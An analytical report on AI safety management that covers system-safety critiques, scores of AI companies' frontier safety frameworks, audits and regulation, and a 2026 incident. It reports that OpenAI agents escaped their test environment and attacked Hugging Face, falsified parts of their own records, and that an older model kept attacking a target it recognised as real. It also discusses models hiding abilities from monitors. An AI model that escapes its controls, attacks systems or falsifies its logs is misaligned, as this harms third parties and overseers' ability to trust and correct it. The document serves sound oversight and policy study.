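Kroll and colleagues do not measure how common these symptoms are. Their main AI example of poor risk perception is an American model that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of each patient's care to represent how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not realise that costs would conceal it. Both sides of the dispute could use this case, because noticing the problem required knowledge of unequal access to care, but the obvious remedy is to have the model predict something other than cost.

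An internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and its risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it. An AI company could likewise respond to a failed safety test by changing the test's assumptions, however good the test was.

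Kroll and colleagues warn against treating an AI company's safety culture as something like an operating system that engineers can install. For example, experiments have found that appointing an official critic has limited effects when colleagues regard the dissent as a formality. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, but NASA launched it anyway. Kroll and colleagues think it matters more whether an organisation has agreed beforehand that a certain kind of concern will be decisive.

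Kroll and colleagues give an example from the software industry, the "error budget" for online services. A team agrees in advance how much its service may fail. A target of 99.9 per cent availability, for instance, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once the team has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features, and managers who override them must go through a formal review. This works partly because downtime costs the company money. Where the harm falls on other people, a company has less reason to impose such limits on itself, and Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation will have to impose them.

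### Danger from the model's own behaviour

Some of these comparisons are weaker for AI agents, which receive a goal and work out how to reach it using software tools. A relief valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a capable agent might detect the monitoring and change its behaviour or conceal its abilities, as Lu and Bengio (2026) point out in *AI Safety*. Managers who followed every procedure would then be acting on false reports.

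Lu and Bengio sort the failures in several AI incidents of 2026 by whether they arose mainly in the model, such as deception, or in the surrounding system, such as weak passwords. Some of Anthropic's security tests suggest how much the model can matter. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. In one incident, an older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real, while in another, a newer model stopped. Two incidents are limited evidence, but the same barrier, isolation from the internet, was missing in both.

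Kroll and colleagues object to treating risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think this draws attention away from harm in existing systems. They also think unexpected behaviour is ordinary in complex systems and is not evidence of new capabilities. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026, which has made it harder to treat dangerous behaviour by agents as hypothetical. However, the agents got out through flaws in the surrounding software, so better control of the system might also have stopped them.

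Bengio and others want to remove the source of such behaviour by designing a different kind of model, called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates what will happen but has no goals of its own. Suppose a separate planning program proposes installing a patch to fix a software fault. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Predefined limits then determine whether the installation goes ahead, needs a person's approval or is blocked.

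Developers would train the Predictor to estimate what the evidence supports, and would never reward it for the effects of its predictions on the world. This is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people. Lu and Bengio describe the design but report no tests of it. Even if it works, someone outside the model still has to set the limits.

### How far machine learning is from safety-critical standards

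The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares the error rate of the best image-recognition program it cites with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, one error in a billion. The program was right 97 per cent of the time on a standard test, so its error rate was 30 million times higher than the baseline. The comparison is rough, because many mistakes on such a test, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would be harmless on the road. It also reflects the technology at the end of 2024. But the report's conclusion that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone does not depend on the exact figures.

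Engineers can try to make up for unreliable components by combining them. If six detectors each miss 3 per cent of objects and fail independently, all six will miss fewer than one object in a billion. But fog may make them all fail at once, just as one budget cut can disable several safeguards at a chemical plant.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) similarly argue in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that two models with the same training data are likely to have similar limitations, so using one to check the other may add little protection.

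The National Academies committee asks for work on both the system and the model. System designers have to expect errors and add safeguards, such as radar that works when a camera fails. But some safeguards depend on the model. If a car's software cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down until it can, which requires the software to report its uncertainty. Uber's test car kept travelling at about 45 mph while its software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg.

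Limits on where a car may drive have the same weakness. A rule that a car may drive itself only in good weather depends on the model if the car uses machine learning to detect fog. The car will break the rule whenever the detector misses fog. The committee restricts its findings to physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids. For these systems, its work gives reasons to improve models but does not support the idea that a better model would be enough to make them safe.

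### Harms that are too severe to learn from

Aviation became safer partly by investigating crashes. Learning from accidents is unacceptable if the accident could be an epidemic that someone caused with a model's help. One level of protection in Google DeepMind's early safety framework required a safety case showing that incidents would stay below a set number. McDermid and colleagues object that any number above zero seems highly undesirable for the gravest harms.

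They suggest counting how often a safeguard has to act, so that developers can learn before anyone is hurt. Suppose a company has three independent safeguards that each stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests that reach them. Of a million such requests, 10,000 will get past the first safeguard, 100 past the second and one past the third. The company can learn a great deal from the 10,000, but one dangerous request still gets through, and more will if the safeguards share a weakness.

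This difference from aviation does not settle whether controls belong in the model. Hazard analysis looks for dangers before an accident, and it can cover the staff who respond to alerts as well as the model they watch. Theft gives technical researchers a better argument for building safety into the model. If someone copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the company's monitoring and staff can no longer restrain that copy, but any protection inside the model remains, at least until the thief retrains it.

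### Whether a general-purpose model can have a complete list of hazards

McDermid and colleagues call work on a model's general abilities "upstream" safety and the analysis of a particular use "downstream" safety. In their example, engineers have to limit the force of a humanoid robot that will touch frail people in a care home, but in a factory, maintenance workers mainly need to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach it.

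Engineers sometimes analyse a component before they know how it will be used. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that might drive one wheel of a car or a whole axle. Even those few arrangements were harder to analyse than a single actual design. A language model has far more possible uses, so listing all its hazards seems impossible.

AI companies narrow the task by focusing on a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. McDermid and colleagues point out that these are not hazards in the traditional sense, because an ability may be harmless or beneficial until somebody uses it for a particular purpose.

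Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model often cannot tell dangerous uses from harmless ones. A phishing email may look like any other work email, because the malicious part is in the linked web page or attached file, which the model does not see. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners. They accept a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

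A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but opposes blanket statements that rule out measures at either level. The two positions are quite close. A developer can list some outputs that a general-purpose model should never produce, but can't list every hazard it might contribute to. Analysts can identify these hazards much better once they know how the model will be used, as Mylius did with the research agent inside an AI company.

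### What tests of a model reveal about its use

Dobbe and the experts he criticises agree that current tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also criticises the form of the tests, most of which resemble questionnaires for language models. It distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can usually do if it tries) from its propensities (what it tends to do). A model might be able to explain how to make a bioweapon but refuse to. A model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it tends to do once it has tools and a task.

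Google DeepMind used tests to argue in a safety case that one of its models was unable to "scheme", or secretly work against the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the relevant system also includes what the model can observe and do in the company, and what evidence reaches its supervisors. A model that lacks an ability in a narrow test may gain it when engineers combine the model with other software.

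Tests can therefore reveal danger more easily than they can establish safety. If a model writes working attack code in a laboratory, anyone who deploys it has to consider what could happen if it did so after deployment. If it fails, the reason may be that the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want "red teaming", in which experts try to make a model misbehave, to serve as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

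McDermid and colleagues note that in some evaluations, tens of per cent of attempts to get round a model's safety rules succeeded. Traditional targets may allow no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations. They add that whether the model's rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used. A shop might tolerate it in a program that suggests recipes, but a bank could not in one that sends payments.

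### Who should be responsible

Dobbe, like Kroll and colleagues, worries about "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the operator of Uber's test car arguably did. Dobbe thinks the 2025 expert report invites such blame when it discusses malfunctions that cause harm that users did not intend. Ordinary users cannot be expected to recognise a model's built-in faults. Developers who know that such faults occur can foresee the harm, so he would make them and the organisations that deploy the model responsible for preventing it.

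*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes the reverse, in which people blame the model. When they say that a model "went rogue", they lose sight of the people who chose its data, ranked its answers and wrote its rules. Singhal also argues that companies' frontier safety frameworks provide security more than safety. Companies use them to check whether a model stays within the companies' own limits, but this does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable to society.

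According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the belief that safety is a property of the model persists because it would be convenient, since a company would be liable only if its model broke a safety guarantee. If safety depends on context, responsibility becomes "extremely messy". A developer could exploit the first view by presenting a well-tested model as proof that it had done enough, or the second by saying that safety was the customer's job. Kroll and colleagues count such disclaimers among the symptoms of kicking the can.

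Some laws already divide safety work between developers and the organisations that use their systems. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people with sufficient authority. Those organisations still need to learn from the developer how the model fails. McDermid and colleagues propose linked safety cases, so that a shipping company using a language model to plan voyages could build on the developer's evidence about the model. The company would still have to show that its crews and procedures could deal with a bad plan.

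### Partial agreement by 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* had already recommended defence in depth, meaning several imperfect layers of protection, some of them outside the model. Lu and Bengio go further and would combine safer models with limits on an agent's tools and permissions, independent checks, and monitoring that the agent cannot reach. They would also refer some decisions to a person for review, but they do not discuss whether that person could overrule a manager who wants the work finished.

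The two sides also still focus on different harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers emerging risks from the most advanced systems and is meant to complement assessments of fairness, accountability and privacy. Kroll and colleagues want "AI safety" to be mainly about the harm that existing systems do to already disadvantaged people.

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. One priority was system safety assessment, which examines a company's processes and incentives as well as its technology. The participants also judged that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and called for research into why companies had not applied them properly. Yet they noted that few AI organisations undergo audits of how they manage safety.

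## Outside assessment of AI companies' safety management

Without audits of safety management, outsiders mostly have to judge AI companies by what they publish. For companies that build the most capable models, the main document is the frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. When researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, compared the frameworks, twelve of the companies had published one and six others had not.

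### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and models of how a risk could turn into harm.
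- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and the measurements that would show it is getting close to that limit.
- Risk treatment covers protection against theft and misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that all of these still work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits the process and what the company tells the public.

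A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention, 10 per cent for a bare acknowledgement and 25 per cent for partial treatment. More complete treatment scores 50, 75 or 90 to 100 per cent. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. They published a score, quotations, reasons and suggestions for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, in more than 100,000 words.

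The overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. OpenAI came second with 33 per cent, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24. The last column of the following table shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Dimension | Lowest to highest | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
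|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8–34% | 18% | 54% |

An imaginary company that combined the best commitments of its competitors would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. The gap is widest in governance. Low scores there are harder to excuse than in risk analysis, because risk committees and internal auditors have a long history in banking and aviation, and any company can adopt them. In risk analysis, even the best commitments combined reach only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks.

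### How a score is built

Anthropic's governance score shows how the arithmetic works. Decision-making has four criteria of equal weight. Anthropic scored 50 for naming the people who own each risk, 0 for a risk committee of managers, 75 for rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and 50 for procedures in an emergency:

(50 + 0 + 75 + 50) / 4 = 43.75, or about 44

Decision-making counts for a quarter of governance, and five other parts make up the rest.

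| Part of governance | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44 | 11.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39 | 7.8 |
| Audit | 20% | 50 | 10.0 |
| Oversight by the board and others | 20% | 50 | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 63 | 6.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 72 | 3.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 48.7 |

Rounded to 49, this joins the scores for identification (26), analysis (21) and treatment (41):

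(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, or about 34 per cent

A single criterion has little effect on a company's overall score. G42 scored 90 for its risk committee, which includes its head of technology risk and its chief lawyer. If Anthropic set up an equally good committee, its governance score would rise by 5.6 points but its overall score by only 1.4. That seems a small increase for a committee that might stop a dangerous release, and a company could gain as much by improving several minor passages of its framework.

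### What the frameworks lacked

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for their rules on when to proceed with a model. Far fewer described anyone whose job was to question those decisions. Only Anthropic had documented an executive risk officer in any detail, and eight companies scored zero on this measure. It was unclear whether Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decisions or checked them. OpenAI had a safety advisory group, but the company's leaders could decide without it.

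Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50 per cent, because its framework came under its ordinary internal audit. It was unclear, though, whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed the procedures. Without internal audits, senior managers depend on reports from the people whose work they are supposed to control, so they may lack observability, one of Leveson's four control conditions.

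No company had stated a measurable risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues wanted a limit that specified both the size of the harm and its probability, such as less than a 1 per cent chance of more than $500 million of damage in a year. xAI had named a size for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage), and OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither gave a probability. A manager could therefore approve a release without breaking either policy, whether they put the chance of such a disaster at one in ten or one in a million.

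Nine of the twelve companies also scored zero on the search for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. Most frameworks list a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe how the company will test for those. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a team to look for new categories of risk, but the version in the study did not. Methods for such a search include STPA and "open-ended" testing, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour without a list of what to look for. Meta did somewhat better at a related task, looking for new risks after a model's release.

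All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Without such a promise, a company could in principle publish the reassuring evaluations and suppress the rest.

Several companies weakened their promises during the assessment. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it would have outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in many places. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company explained the changes clearly. In February 2026, after the period the scores cover, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it published long explanations that let outsiders argue with the decision.

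### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies that have no safety framework and what happens to employees who raise concerns. Reading frameworks reveals little about either. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence included company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered.

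Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew. The institute set no fixed weights, so one expert could treat a company's legal structure as decisive while another gave more weight to its treatment of whistleblowers. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI and two companies without frameworks, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

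In governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai got an F. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta described a reasonable one in its survey answers, but the experts marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. The experts had almost no evidence about some of the failing companies. Some experts found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation. An F can therefore mean that a company behaved badly or that it disclosed almost nothing.

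Five companies appear in both assessments.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance | Index, safety framework | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F |

Both assessments put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about Google DeepMind, which has the worst SaferAI governance score of the five and the third-best grade in the index. Part of the reason is that they define "governance" differently. Three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mission. Risk officers and audits come under its grade for safety frameworks, so a reader who wants to know whether a company has anyone in charge of safety could easily look at the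 wrong grade.

The agreement at the top is also weaker confirmation than it seems. The institute's own experts graded the safety frameworks, but the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on its evidence. The experts also saw newer versions of some frameworks, including Anthropic's after the company had dropped its promise to pause.

The experts' written comments are more useful to a company than its grade. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the safety advisory group, and that Google DeepMind appoint a risk officer and arrange independent audits. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Surveys of companies seldom cover these questions about authority.

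### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

An assessor who can enter the company may learn whether staff follow the documents. One established form of such assessment is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. A certification body typically examines the documents first, then interviews staff and inspects records, and returns for shorter checks in later years.

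A certificate is some evidence that a company conducts internal audits, which seven frameworks did not mention. But the company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and largely decides how much risk is acceptable. A certificate for one department gives no assurance about the researchers training the next model. The certification body also depends on fees from the companies it assesses.

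The standard has a further weakness for the companies in the SaferAI study. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. A hospital can describe what its sepsis alarm is for and who will use it, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to consider uses it did not intend. The review found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

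Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems into three types: those where scientists do not agree on a method, those where common practice in AI conflicts with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but companies have not done it properly. The distinction helps in judging a low score, because an assessor can fairly blame a company for lacking an internal auditor but not for lacking a measurement that nobody has invented. However, the review leaves out governance to keep its scope manageable, so it offers little help with the dimension where SaferAI found the widest gap.

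### Proposals for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which outside auditors would use non-public information to check companies' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards. Auditors might examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how much computing power each project received, and records of management decisions. They would also interview staff.

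Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its employees use. Brundage and colleagues argue, as system safety engineers would, that testing one component can mislead because risk also comes from computer hardware and from how managers make decisions.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. They accept that levels 3 and 4 are not yet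 feasible.

Auditors would attach conditions to their findings, because a finding can become out of date within days if the company changes the model. For instance, a report might be valid only until the next major release. Auditors would periodically conduct a thorough review of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, while software would continuously monitor faster-changing ones.

Much of the proposal deals with the risk that auditors will be too friendly to the companies they audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between an auditing job and an AI company. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accountants, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

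Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Those were tests of models, so they do not show that auditing a company's management would have similar results. An audit report also does not stop a release by itself, just as the auditors' warnings at Bhopal did not get the plant repaired. Unlike the US Navy's submarine inspectors, an AI auditor would need a law, a customer or an insurer to give a bad report any force.

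Some companies already promise limited audits. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance. An auditor checking compliance could confirm that a company held every required meeting without having to assess whether the decisions made there were sensible.

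### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

Two sets of rules mean that frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. Under the Code, signatories are also expected to assign responsibility for managing risk at different levels of the company, which addresses several of the gaps that SaferAI found. The AI Office checks what the companies submit, and under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to demand further information and impose fines since August 2026.

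California's law, SB 53, relies more on the public. Large frontier developers must publish their frameworks and explain how they manage risks, including those from models they use only internally. If a company significantly changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons, so an unexplained revision like xAI's would now be a problem. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

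As a side effect, the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer the vague wording that scored badly in the SaferAI study, because a statement that a company "may consider" testing is much harder to break than a promise to test every model each month.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 is meant to let companies design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. By November 2026, California still had to settle how detailed a framework should be, which companies the rules should cover and how to sort the incident reports. The report also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate what companies tell it.

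Employees could provide some of the missing checks, since they know whether managers follow the framework. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed whom SB 53 protects. In an earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributes the law's overall weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

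New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring independent audits. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced AB 1, which would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports AB 1 because he thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been, though he expects AB 1's technical faults to need fixing.

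### What a higher score is worth

SaferAI's scores measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practices may exceed or fall short of what it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, although it had promised to share its test results. The scores also reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could score well for setting a danger threshold that no model would ever reach.

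Two earlier cases suggest that scoring companies' documents is more useful for identifying those with no safety management than for ranking those that have some. A reader of Uber's documents could have quickly discovered that it had no safety division or safety plan. Cruise would probably have scored much better because it had senior safety staff and a crisis team, yet one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

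The rankings also depend on judgement. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one percentage point. One criterion, having an oversight body outside the board of directors, is worth 2.5 per cent of the total. Anthropic scored 75 on it for a trust that it consults about changes to its policy, and OpenAI scored 0. That difference adds 1.9 points to Anthropic's score, so OpenAI would have come first if the researchers had given the trust no credit. SaferAI publishes its reasons, so readers can at least dispute such choices. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

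A company may also score low because its framework has a different aim from the one being assessed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an unscored comparison by the evaluator METR, notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus only on catastrophes. Cohere scored 8 per cent partly because its framework was measured against a purpose it only partly shares.

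The graders have their own aims. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses, and G42 ranked third. The AI Safety Index gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could manage its present risks well and reasonably disagree with that call. These are only two of 37 indicators, so they can't explain why so many companies did badly, but they make the index partly a measure of agreement with the institute.

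The assessors are also a small group. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on the scoring study, the auditing proposal and the list of open problems. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, graded companies for the index and contributed to the auditing proposal. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These ties are normal in a young field with few experts, and they don't show bias. But several assessments from overlapping groups are less reassuring than the same number from unconnected ones, and the auditing proposal's waiting periods would be hard to apply with so few qualified people.

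Nobody has shown that companies with higher scores have fewer incidents. Stelling and colleagues treat the link between better frameworks and lower risk as an assumption. They took their criteria from older industries, where the evidence that safety management systems prevent accidents is limited. The research that Leveson cites found that safe companies differed from unsafe ones mainly in their top managers' concern for safety and in their safety information systems. The closest criteria in the SaferAI study, on the tone leaders set and on systems for tracking risks, make up less than 2 per cent of the total between them. A low weight for tone may be sensible, because published statements don't show whether executives are sincere, but it means that the study hardly measures top managers' concern for safety, the factor with the best evidence behind it.

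It would be difficult to test directly whether the scores predict incidents. The companies with the highest scores also have some of the most capable models and disclose more than most, so a simple count of known incidents could make them look the most dangerous. Researchers would have to adjust for how many people use each model, what it can do and how openly the company reports mistakes. Even then, with twelve companies, a correlation between scores and incidents would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

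Following the same companies over several years would work better. Researchers could check whether incidents became rarer or less serious after a company appointed a risk officer or began internal audits, compared with companies that did neither. California's incident reports might supply some of the data, but *Trust but Verify* warns that the state has yet to ensure that companies report enough. Until then, buyers can use the grades to compare how suppliers govern themselves, as eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests, but they will need other evidence about how safely a particular model performs in use.

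## The 2026 incidents at AI companies and the controls that followed

Anthropic and OpenAI ranked in the top two in both outside assessments of AI companies' safety frameworks. In 2026 each reported that its models had acted on other organisations' computers in ways nobody intended. Uber had no safety division, among other gaps that investigators could easily identify. OpenAI and Anthropic had monitoring and written policies, so their incidents are a harder test of the idea that missing safety management causes accidents.

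OpenAI's case is the more serious. In July, the company was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What OpenAI's policies covered

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The policy focuses on models that OpenAI plans to release, and requires safeguards during development only for models that reach "Critical", its highest danger level.

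OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also covers the risk that some models used only by employees could get round human oversight. OpenAI therefore had a written policy on roughly this kind of danger two months before the break-in.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The *Preparedness Framework* did not require safeguards during the model's development unless managers had rated it Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that Europe's rules may not cover such a model either. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

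### Warnings before the attack

Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The following timeline draws on Constantin's article, OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

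| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI sees models escaping their test environment and lets the evaluation run |
| 4 July | An internal service goes down after agents compromise it |
| 5 July | OpenAI begins to handle the failure as a security incident |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI starts new hacking tests, which launch tens of thousands of agents |
| 11 July | About 700 agents are taking part in the attack on Hugging Face |
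| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, for reasons METR does not know |

OpenAI started the new tests two days after it began treating the earlier failure as a security incident. Either the staff who launched the tests knew about the failure and misjudged how dangerous it was, or the warning had not reached them.

### Who was watching in July

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. That is around nine a minute, too many for a person to follow. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

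OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on models its staff used at work and on its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had also switched off certain safeguards for the July tests so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The company's technical report concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

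Uber had made similar choices about its operator cameras and the Volvo's emergency brake. OpenAI had a better reason to switch some protections off, because evaluators learn little about whether a model can carry out an attack if it refuses to try. That is a reason to disable refusals but not monitoring, since a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm need not affect the result. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July.

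Monitoring might not have caught everything, because agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although only on a small scale. Lu and Bengio had warned of such false reports.

METR's investigation reveals more about the agents than about the company. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the incidents in training, and METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the attack or planned to prevent another. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it disclosed any important redactions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report. The lawyers who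 reviewed Cruise's robotaxi crash examined the company's managers but not the engineering, which is nearly the reverse of what METR did.

### OpenAI's pauses and the September alert

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted these runs one by one as it secured them. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

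OpenAI also set a rule that the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives staff a reason to pause when they are unsure, even if a manager with a deadline might prefer to wait.

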